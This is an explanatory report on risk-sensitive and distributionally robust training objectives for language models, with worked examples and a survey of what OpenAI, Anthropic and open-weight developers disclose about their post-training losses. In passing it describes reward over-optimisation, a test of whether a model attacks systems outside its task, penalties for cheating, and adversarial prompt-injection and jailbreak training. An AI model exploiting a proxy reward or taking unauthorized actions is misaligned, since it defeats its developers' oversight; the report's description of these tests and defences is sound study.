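# Robust and Risk-Sensitive Objectives in Frontier Language Model Training: How Common They Are and Why

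## What risk-neutral, risk-sensitive and robust objectives are

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pre-train the network on trillions of tokens from the web, books and code, which produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, writes software or operates tools. Much of post-training consists of maximising an objective, a number that measures how well the model is doing. This objective is usually an average. The developer scores many outputs and adjusts the model to raise the mean score.

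In an average, good outcomes can offset bad ones. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that has the best outcome for most patients but harms a minority. A planner who considers only the mean may well choose it. Researchers in finance, operations research and robotics have developed objectives that would lead to a different choice. Some give more weight to the worst outcomes, and others require good performance under the least favourable of several possible worlds. Developers of language models could use the same objectives.

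### Post-training in brief

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token, using the same loss as in pre-training. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this step used about 10,000 examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) and about a million for the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 (2024).

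Imitation needs somebody to write the good answer, and it is often easier to recognise one. So the developer next shows people (or, increasingly, other models) two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. From many such comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a network that gives any response a score. The standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

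$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the language model. The model is treated as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. It generates sampled responses, called rollouts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for the update, compares each rollout's score with the scores of others for the same prompt.

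Developers don't need a reward model for some tasks, because a program can check the result. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs unit tests on code, and returns a reward that is usually 0 or 1. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, calls such a reward exact and a learned reward a proxy. The reward is exact only for what the check covers, since code can pass its tests and still be wrong. DeepSeek's R1 made this kind of training famous in 2025, when it still took a small part of the compute. Lambert reports 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, against 2.8 million for pre-training the underlying model. The share has grown since, and the tasks now include environments, which have tools and a state, and in which the model acts over many steps. Several developers also train a separate specialist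 for each field and merge them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which one model learns to match the specialists on its own rollouts. Kimi K3 has nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra have more than ten each.

### The average and its alternatives

Write $x$ for a prompt from a dataset $D$, $y$ for a response, $\pi$ for the policy and $r$ for the reward. The ordinary objective is the expected reward:

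$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

This objective is risk-neutral because it depends only on the mean reward. Two policies with the same mean are equally good under it, even if the rewards of one vary much more. In classical reinforcement learning, the reward is a sum over many steps, with later steps discounted. Training on human preferences usually treats a whole response as one action with one reward.

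Suppose policy A always earns a reward of 0.8, while policy B earns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. B has the higher mean reward, 0.9, so a risk-neutral developer trains towards B. B is plainly better if a 0 means a clumsy paragraph, but many people would prefer A if a 0 means a deleted database.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) makes the second preference precise. It is the average reward over the worst stated fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. In a form suited to rewards, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use for training, it reads

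$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta\in\mathbb{R}}\Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big]\Big\}$$

where $Z$ is the reward, $(\cdot)_+$ keeps the positive part and sets the rest to zero, and $\eta$ settles at the threshold of the bad tail. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the worst tenth of B's outcomes consists entirely of failures, so B scores 0, while A still scores 0.8. The verdict depends on $\alpha$. For any fraction of 10% or more, B's CVaR is $1 - 0.1/\alpha$, which climbs to 0.8 when $\alpha$ reaches one half. A developer who cares about the worst fifth prefers A; one who cares about the worst three fifths prefers B. At $\alpha = 1$ the tail is the whole distribution and CVaR is the mean.

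A common shorthand defines CVaR as the mean of the outcomes at or below the threshold, but it can give the wrong value for 0-or-1 rewards. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, note that it holds only if the probability of an outcome exactly at the threshold is zero. Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, gives an example in which the shorthand yields an average loss of 20 over the worst tenth of outcomes, while the exact calculation yields 30. The shorthand is also wrong for the worst fifth of Policy B's outcomes. The threshold there is 1, and every outcome is at or below 1, so the shorthand returns the plain mean of 0.9. The exact value is 0.5, since half of the worst fifth are failures.

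CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. The entropic risk measure keeps every outcome but averages an exponential of the reward, so that low rewards weigh more:

$$\rho_\lambda(Z) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda Z}\big]$$

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) uses a positive parameter for risk aversion and a negative one for risk seeking, and the measure tends to the mean as the parameter goes to zero. Other authors reverse the sign, so it is worth checking the convention before reading a formula. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an approximation for small $\lambda$. In the sign convention above, the measure is roughly the mean minus $\lambda/2$ times the variance. For the two policies, $\lambda = 1$ gives B a value of about 0.84, still above A's 0.8,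 but at $\lambda = 2$ B drops to about 0.75. The two are equal near $\lambda = 1.5$. With $\lambda = -1$, B rises to about 0.93. A stays at 0.8 throughout because its reward doesn't vary. When a task runs over many steps, the developer must also choose whether to apply the measure once to the total reward or again at every step, and Bahrami and colleagues describe the two versions as not directly comparable.

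CVaR and the entropic measure are both risk-sensitive objectives: they depend on the spread or the tail of the reward under a distribution that the developer takes as given. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) drops that last assumption. The prompts in training may not resemble the prompts in use, so the developer names a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that might turn up and maximises performance under the worst of them:

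$$\max_\pi\; \min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the same thing with losses in place of rewards. Everything turns on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. One can admit every distribution within some distance of the training data, but a wide set contains worlds that nobody will ever meet, and the model pays in ordinary performance for protection against them. Sagawa and colleagues instead divide the data into known groups and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of the groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on a single group, so the problem shrinks to a worst-group objective, with $P_g$ for the prompts of group $g$:

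$$\max_\pi\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_g,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

A robust objective can have no effect on the trained model. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, once on the average loss and once on the worst-group loss. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, and a perfect fit is optimal under either objective. Both scored 41.1% on the worst group of the test set, although their average accuracy was near 95%. When the researchers added a penalty strong enough to prevent the perfect fit, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with the average loss and 86.7% with the worst-group loss.

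CVaR is a risk-sensitive objective, but it is also a form of DRO. Chow and colleagues use the fact that CVaR equals a worst-case average in which an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, so $\alpha$ fixes the set of distributions. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the adversary may multiply by ten, which raises B's chance of failure from 0.1 to 1 and again gives a score of 0.

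### Five places where a bad case can lie

Calling a training method robust means little unless we know what it is robust to. Rigter distinguishes chance in how an episode turns out from ignorance about the environment, and points out that the most common robust method addresses only the ignorance. It maximizes the average outcome in the worst plausible environment, but doesn't account for how much outcomes vary by chance within that environment. In post-training, things can go wrong in more than these two ways.

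Bad cases can occur among the responses to a single prompt, because the policy samples and may give ninety-nine decent answers and one terrible one. They can occur among prompts and tasks, when the model does well on common requests but fails on a rare kind. They can also occur among environments and users, when the tools, the state of the machine or the user's habits differ from those in training. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) treats each environment as a group and applies the worst-group objective to these groups.

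The reward can also be wrong. A reward model may give a bad answer a high score, and training will find such answers because it searches for high scores. Lambert recounts an experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains on the reward model it was optimising no longer carried over to the other one. This is over-optimisation, which means training past the point where a rising measured reward still indicates better behaviour. Finally, the preference labels used to train the reward model can contain errors. The Bradley-Terry formula allows only for noise that fades as the gap in quality between two answers widens. It has no term for an annotator who clicks the wrong button one time in twenty, however obvious the choice.

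An objective that protects against risk in one place may not do so in another. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of prompt. B might fail one time in ten on every prompt, or it might always succeed on nine kinds and always fail on the tenth.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B, failures spread evenly | Policy B, failures all on one kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
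| CVaR at 10% over the responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Worst group, with each kind of prompt as a group | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

A developer who applies CVaR to the responses for each prompt, and then averages over prompts, rejects B when the failures are spread across users and accepts it when they all affect the same users. A developer who uses the worst-group objective accepts B in the first case and rejects it in the second. Neither objective helps when the reward itself is wrong. If the reward model gives full marks to a confident falsehood, that response counts as a success in every row of the table.

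When rewards are 0 or 1, the pass rate on a single prompt (the share of rollouts that succeed) determines the whole reward distribution. No sensible risk measure prefers a lower pass rate to a higher one, so on one prompt risk aversion never reverses the ranking by mean reward. (Policy A's steady 0.8 is possible only with graded rewards.) The ranking can change once the developer averages over prompts. Under CVaR at 10%, a prompt contributes nothing until its pass rate exceeds 90%, so the objective rewards perfecting what the model can nearly do already, but not raising the pass rate on a hard prompt from 20% to 60%. Risk aversion over responses can therefore lead to lower pass rates on hard prompts than maximizing the plain average would.

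### Regularisers

Developers who maximise an average do not let the optimiser run free. They add a regulariser, a term or rule that limits how the model changes. The most common one in training on human preferences is the KL penalty, a charge on the policy for differing from a reference model, which is a frozen earlier copy, most often the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

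The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows large when the policy puts much probability on text that was very unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Lambert explains that the penalty is used because the reward is a proxy and the starting model is already good, so a policy far from the starting model has probably exploited the proxy. Other regularisers include a trust region, which limits how far one update may move from the policy that produced the rollouts, and the extra term in InstructGPT that continued training on next-word prediction over pre-training text.

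The penalty does not make the objective sensitive to spread. If A and B are equally far from the reference model, their penalties are equal and B still scores higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, A scores higher only if B's divergence exceeds A's by more than 1, and then only because A is closer to the reference model, not because it is steadier.

### A test for explicit robust objectives

An objective counts as explicitly robust here if its formula either weights bad cases beyond their frequency or optimises against a stated set of possibilities. The classification depends on the formula as the developer wrote it, and is always given with the place where it applies. This rule is deliberately strict. Theorists can show that a KL penalty is equivalent to a guard against the worst case over reward errors. If equivalence were enough, almost every language model trained on human preferences would qualify,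 and asking how common robust training is would be pointless. Where a developer has published no formula, the objective is left unclassified rather than counted as not robust.

Risk-averse training of the kind that Liu and colleagues study is a clear case. They object to safety constraints on expected harm because very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average. Their own method builds on an earlier one that maximises

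$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big], \qquad Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

where $G$ is the reward less the KL charge for that response. To this they add a policy that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so that a user can choose the degree of caution when the model is already in service. The formula weights the worst responses to a prompt beyond their frequency and passes. It passes in that place alone, though: the outer expectation is a plain average over prompts, and the reward model's scores go in unquestioned.

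The KL-penalised average is clearly neither risk-sensitive nor robust, because it weights each outcome by its probability and includes no set of possibilities over which to take a worst case. Adding varied environments or adversarial prompts does not change this, since the objective is still an average, only over a different distribution. Such additions may reduce rare failures more than any change of formula would, but they are a different kind of remedy and need a separate count.

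An average of a transformed reward is a borderline case. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) describes risk sensitivity as passing the total reward $R$ through a utility function $U$ and maximising $\mathbb{E}[U(R)]$. If $U(R) = -e^{-\lambda R}$ with positive $\lambda$, this objective ranks policies exactly as the entropic measure of $R$ does, although in the training code it looks like an ordinary mean reward. Such an objective counts as risk-sensitive if the developer states both the original reward and a transform that makes low values count for more. A reward that simply assigns −10 to a dangerous answer does not count, because there is no original reward to compare it with, so we can't say the answer has been overweighted. Under a 0-or-1 reward the distinction makes no practical difference, because any increasing transform replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, and the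 average still rises and falls with the pass rate alone.

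## What developers disclose about their training objectives

The test for explicit robust objectives requires the formula for the developer's training objective, or a description exact enough to replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic published such formulas for their assistants in 2022. Their recent documents mostly describe testing and include a few informative phrases about rewards and penalties.

### The formulas of 2022

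InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, had a pipeline of three steps, which the newsletter Interconnects, in *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, treats as the first canonical recipe. The last step was reinforcement learning against a reward model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small, and the company's paper printed the objective. With $D_{\text{pre}}$ for the pre-training text, it was

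$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

and the paper gave the coefficients too, with $\beta$ at 0.02. Both expectations are plain averages, so InstructGPT was trained on a KL-penalised average and fails the test.

Anthropic was just as open that year in its first long paper on training an assistant with human feedback. The reward was a preference model's score minus a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, and the researchers said a penalty this small might be unnecessary. This objective also fails the test for a robust or risk-sensitive objective.

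We can't infer much about a 2026 model from either formula. Nathan Lambert says in the Interconnects conversation that developers have replaced almost every piece of the InstructGPT recipe within four years. They now use few human demonstrations, and reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. He limits part of this to what is publicly known, and he is guessing when he says synthetic preferences now matter more than human ones.

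### OpenAI's system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model, mainly to report safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has one paragraph on reinforcement learning, in its section on data and training. OpenAI writes that its models learn to "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes", and that reasoning helps them follow the company's policies. The paragraph names no algorithm, source of reward or regulariser. It seems to be stock text, since the corresponding paragraph in the GPT-5.5 card, published in April, opens with the same sentences.

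OpenAI's more useful statements about training appear in later chapters, where it explains a test result. In one test, researchers hid another prize in the infrastructure around a very hard hacking exercise, to see whether the model would attack systems outside its task. OpenAI says it built no training environments to match this test, but that its "training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions when they arise across other tasks." The reward therefore includes a penalty for cheating, though its size is unknown. Like the reward of −10 for a dangerous answer, this penalty does not make the objective robust, since the model may still be maximising a plain average.

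Astra was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. While looking for the cause, OpenAI described its own reward in hedged terms, reporting that it was "fairly confident" that there were "no significant direct CoT grading pressures". The second phrase means that the reward did not, to any large extent, score the reasoning text itself.

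OpenAI credits Astra's resistance to manipulation partly to "new robustness safety training techniques", which the overview does not name. The chapter on prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) describes adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red produces attacks and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. This could still be training for average performance, on a harsher set of prompts. But if OpenAI keeps retraining the attacker to find the attacks that currently work best against the model, the procedure comes close to the max-min problem of distributionally robust optimization. The published description fits both possibilities, so this report leaves the objective unclassified.

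OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This resembles the policy of Liu and colleagues, which takes the degree of risk aversion as an input, but the feature does not require a risk measure. A developer could get the same behaviour by training on average reward with two sets of grading rules and a signal indicating which set applies.

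OpenAI uses a worst-case measure in its evaluation of jailbreaks over several turns, where the model faces $n$ attacks and passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If the model resists each attack independently with probability $q$, its success rate is $q^n$, so a model that resists 99% of single attacks scores only 37% at $n = 100$. OpenAI presents this measure only as an evaluation, but a developer could train on it, for instance by scoring each group of $n$ rollouts by its worst member. That objective would count as robust because it weights bad outcomes beyond their frequency.

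Later releases rely on the same descriptions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes the two smaller models as trained "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026, again has a section called "Model Data and Training". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a sentence about rare failures from this card. According to that sentence, OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw jailbreak resistance get worse. OpenAI could have done this with new data, a different reward or different instructions at deployment, and the quoted sentence doesn't show which.

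### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's system cards are long but devote very little space to training. In the contents list of the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the sections on the training process, crowd workers and usage policy all start on page 10, so the account of training takes up less than a page. Anthropic released its newest models in November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found "no meaningful differences" between the training summary in their card and earlier ones. *Behold Mythos!*, an outside account of the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists "training data and methods" among the things Anthropic did not disclose.

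Anthropic's disclosures mostly describe the purpose of its training. According to an unofficial copy of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant whose behaviour fits Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants the model to have. Many different losses could serve that aim. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions a test variant "with reduced safety training", so the company can reduce safety training separately, but we can't infer the formula for that training from this. The word "optimized" can also mislead. When Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5 "is not a model optimized for cyber capabilities", it means that it did not target those skills in training.

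Google, Meta and xAI each described part of their training in 2025, but none of these descriptions includes a formula for the loss. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned verifiable rewards and rewards from generative models. The xAI card for Grok 4 listed human feedback, verifiable rewards and grading by models. Meta described Llama 4's post-training as light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO (training directly on preference pairs). All three companies have since released newer models. Meta's description came from an announcement because the company released no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI notes in *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Google published its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

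### The transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score developers on how much they disclose. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the drop may be because the 2025 edition added new questions and companies.

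The index covers 15 areas and lists training data, training compute, usage and economic impact as the topics on which companies are most opaque. Training methods are not on that list, but a developer can sometimes satisfy a question about methods without disclosing much. The first edition, in 2023, had an indicator for "model objectives" that a developer could satisfy by explaining the purpose of a training stage, such as making the model less harmful. The developer did not have to state the loss, so readers might still not know whether training minimized an average or a worst case.

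The scores also vary with the type of customer a company serves. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* site reports that the four companies that sell to other businesses earned about five times as many points on upstream matters (the data, labour, compute and methods behind a model) as the nine that sell partly or wholly to consumers. The researchers conclude that disclosure mainly reflects how much a company prioritises transparency. If so, a company's silence about its objective is better evidence of its publishing habits than of how it trains its models.

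### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires developers to document some of the missing information but gives the public no right to see it. Under Annex XI, a provider's technical documentation for a general-purpose model must include the training methods and techniques, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The provider must keep this documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, and to national authorities, which are bound by confidentiality. Models with open weights under a free licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Annex XI also does not clearly require a formula for the objective, so a provider might try to comply with a phrase like "helpful and harmless answers".

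Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a different set of facts, listed in Annex XII. These include the architecture, licence, input formats and training data, but not the training objective. The Act also requires a public summary of the training content, which covers only data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text data. This suggests that comparisons still feed part of the reward, but the summary doesn't describe how the training combines them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) follows the same template, with boxes for the type of data and broad ranges for its size.

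The eight-page *DeepSeek V4 Technical Documentation* (DeepSeek, 2026) shows how misleading such filings can be about training. It covers nearly the same items as Annex XII, although it does not cite the Act. It describes everything after pre-training as an "Optimization Training Phase", in which the company typically builds a set of question-answer pairs, by hand or automatically, and trains the model on them. It mentions no reward or reinforcement learning. It names an optimiser, Muon, but this reveals little about the objective, because an optimiser only turns the slope of a loss into changes in the network's weights and works with almost any loss.

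According to Interconnects' summary of DeepSeek's technical report on V4, each of the specialist models behind V4 went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its own field. A reader of this filing alone would wrongly conclude that V4 learned purely by imitation.

### What can be inferred from silence

When a developer's documents contain no robust objective, the developer may not use one, may use one and not have thought it worth mentioning, or may be keeping it secret. How far silence should move us depends on how likely a developer that did use one would be to mention it. Write $R$ for "the developer uses an explicit robust objective" and $S$ for "its documents mention none". Bayes' rule gives

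$$\frac{P(R\mid S)}{P(\neg R\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid R)}{P(S\mid \neg R)}\cdot\frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)}$$

A developer that doesn't use a robust or risk-sensitive objective will almost always be silent about such objectives, so $P(S\mid\neg R)$ is close to 1. Suppose we initially think that one developer in ten uses one. If developers that use one would mention it 95% of the time, as we might expect of a company that publishes its full loss function, silence lowers the probability that a developer uses one from 10% to about 0.6%. If they would mention it only 5% of the time, silence lowers that probability only to about 9.5%.

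The system cards of closed developers are much more like the second case. The training section of the Astra card doesn't name even an ordinary algorithm, so there is little reason to expect it to name an unusual one. The lack of any mention is still slight evidence against use, because a company would have some reason to advertise a formal guard against rare disasters in a document about safety. But doing so would also tell competitors how the company trains, and OpenAI publicly credited "new robustness safety training techniques" without naming them.

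A report that leaves out a method is also weaker evidence that the developer didn't use it than a report that describes an alternative. In its list of 2026 recipes, Interconnects writes that the report on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has "No mention" of multi-teacher on-policy distillation. For Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, it describes a different way of merging specialist models, in which Microsoft collects their written solutions and fine-tunes a model on them. That description gives us reason to think Microsoft merged its specialists without on-policy distillation.

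Developers who publish their formulas may differ from those who don't. Lambert, who helped build the open OLMo 3 model at the Allen Institute for AI, says in the Interconnects conversation that its three-stage training recipe is unrepresentative of frontier laboratories, partly because a small organisation cannot coordinate the many specialised efforts that a more complicated recipe needs. Large closed companies have more staff to try unusual objectives and far more users who could encounter a rare failure, so they may use robust objectives more often than open developers do. But they may also have found that better data and more testing deal with the same failures. Their public documents don't show which is true, so a count based on open reports may not hold for OpenAI or Anthropic.

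## The reinforcement learning objectives in open-weight model reports

Developers that release a model's weights often publish the training loss in a technical report, so we can apply the test for explicit robust objectives directly to the formula. We survey six reports from five developers: Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026) from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). We include Microsoft's report because it is detailed, whether or not the model's weights are open. None of the six contains an explicit robust objective, although Microsoft's safety reward comes close.

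### How GRPO works in MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft trained three specialist models: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. All three learned by GRPO, with different prompts and rewards. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G = 128$ rollouts. A program, an AI judge or a reward model gives rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$, and the algorithm converts the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than its group:

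$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

In a group of five rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4$. The success has an advantage of $0.8/0.4 = 2$, and each failure has $-0.2/0.4 = -0.5$. If four of the five succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.5 and the single failure has −2. If all five fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no learning signal.

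A rare success gets +2 just as a rare failure gets −2, and the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the −2 is not a special penalty on rare failures. Dividing by the standard deviation does change how much each prompt counts, and theorists have worked out the attitude to risk that this implies.

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The model then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(w_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

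where $|y_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens and $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. The clip is a trust region. Microsoft sets the lower bound at 0.4 and lets the upper bound move between 2.5 and 5, with a controller that widens it when the model's output becomes too predictable. Suppose a token in a successful rollout had a probability of 0.10 and the updates have raised it to 0.30. The ratio is 3, so with the upper bound at 2.5 the objective gives no further credit for raising the probability. The min in the formula does not refer to a worst outcome. It picks the lower of two estimates of the value of the same change.

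The outer expectation is an average over prompts and rollouts, and the formula has no KL penalty. In practice, Microsoft divides by the number of tokens in the whole training batch, so prompts with longer answers get more weight, whether the answers are good or bad.

### Which prompts reach the update

Microsoft AI discards many prompts before the update. The model first writes 16 rollouts for each prompt, and the system drops the prompt unless 1 to 12 of them succeed (a pass rate between 0.05 and 0.8). The remaining prompts get the full 128 rollouts, and a second filter keeps only those with a pass rate from 0.1 to 0.8. Microsoft AI explains that a group in which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail gives little relative signal to learn from.

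The filter removes the hardest prompts, which a worst-group objective would emphasize. A prompt that the model solves one time in twenty has a 44% chance of producing no success in the first 16 rollouts. If it passes that stage, it needs 13 successes in 128 rollouts, but the expected number is about 6, so it almost never reaches training.

The filter also removes the prompts that matter for tail risk over responses. With 0-or-1 rewards, a developer who maximised CVaR at 10% would learn only from prompts with pass rates above 90%, and Microsoft drops every prompt above 80%. If the model answers a request correctly 95 times in 100, the filter drops that prompt, so the five failures have no influence on the update.

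Microsoft's filter uses the current model's pass rate, so a hard prompt returns to training once the model solves it one time in ten. Keeping the hardest prompts would also do little under GRPO. If all 128 responses to a prompt fail, their advantages are zero, and giving the prompt more weight has no effect. A developer who wanted a worst-group objective on top of GRPO would need another source of signal for these prompts, such as hints, partial credit or a stronger model's solutions.

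Zhipu AI instead selects problems by difficulty. For mathematics and science, the *GLM-5* team focused training on problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve. This resembles a worst-group objective more closely, but Zhipu AI chose the problems based on an older model's failures and still averages the loss over them.

Microsoft and Moonshot AI also put less pressure on the model to be brief when prompts are hard. Microsoft's length penalty is proportional to the pass rate. With its usual coefficient of 0.25, a rollout of maximum length loses 0.2 on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.8 and 0.025 on one with a rate of 0.1. Moonshot AI alternates between training with and without a token budget, and enforces the budget only on prompts where the model's mean accuracy exceeds a threshold. Both rules stop the pressure for short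 answers from hurting accuracy on hard prompts, but neither gives failures extra weight.

### The six objectives compared

The table lists the objectives by date. The "KL penalty" column covers reinforcement learning only, not distillation.

| Report | Date | Algorithm | Advantage | KL penalty | Reward sources | Tail or worst-case term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 2025 | GRPO | Reward minus mean | By domain; weak or absent for mathematics | Rules for reasoning and agent tasks; generative reward model with rubrics for general tasks | None |
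| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | January 2026 | Separate reinforcement learning for each teacher, then multi-teacher distillation | Not stated with the teachers' training | Not stated with the teachers' training | Programs, unit tests, language-model judges with rubrics, a visual checker for web pages | None in the distillation loss |
| *Kimi K2.5* | February 2026 | Own clipped policy objective | Reward minus mean | No; squared penalty for moving away from the policy that wrote the rollouts | Rules, generative reward models, task-specific scores for images | None on the reward |
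| *GLM-5* | 2026 | GRPO with IcePop for reasoning; a group-wise objective for agents; distillation at the end | Mean and standard deviation for reasoning; mean only for agents | No | Rules, trained reward models, generative reward models | None |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | June 2026 | GRPO for specialists, then multi-teacher distillation | Not stated; settings close to earlier DeepSeek work | Not stated; settings close to earlier DeepSeek work | Rules and tests; generative reward model with rubrics | None |
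| Microsoft AI | 2026 | GRPO with a moving clip | Mean and standard deviation | No | Answer checks, code execution, AI judges, reward model trained on human preferences | None; unsafe answers get the minimum reward |

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgement, often against a list of criteria. IcePop is a rule for ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model on them.

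The developers all maximize average reward but differ on most other details of the objective. Zhipu AI divides by the standard deviation in one training stage but not in another. Microsoft weights all tokens equally, while DeepSeek-V3.2's formula first averages within each response, so a long answer counts no more than a short one. DeepSeek found that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by domain, and Zhipu AI removed the penalty to speed up improvement.

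Some of the formulas can't be taken literally. Zhipu AI's formula for agent training averages $r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x)$ over a group, where $\bar r(x)$ is the group's mean reward. This average is always zero because the differences cancel. The team presumably meant to multiply each difference by the log-probability of its rollout, as in an ordinary policy gradient. With that correction, the objective is a plain average.

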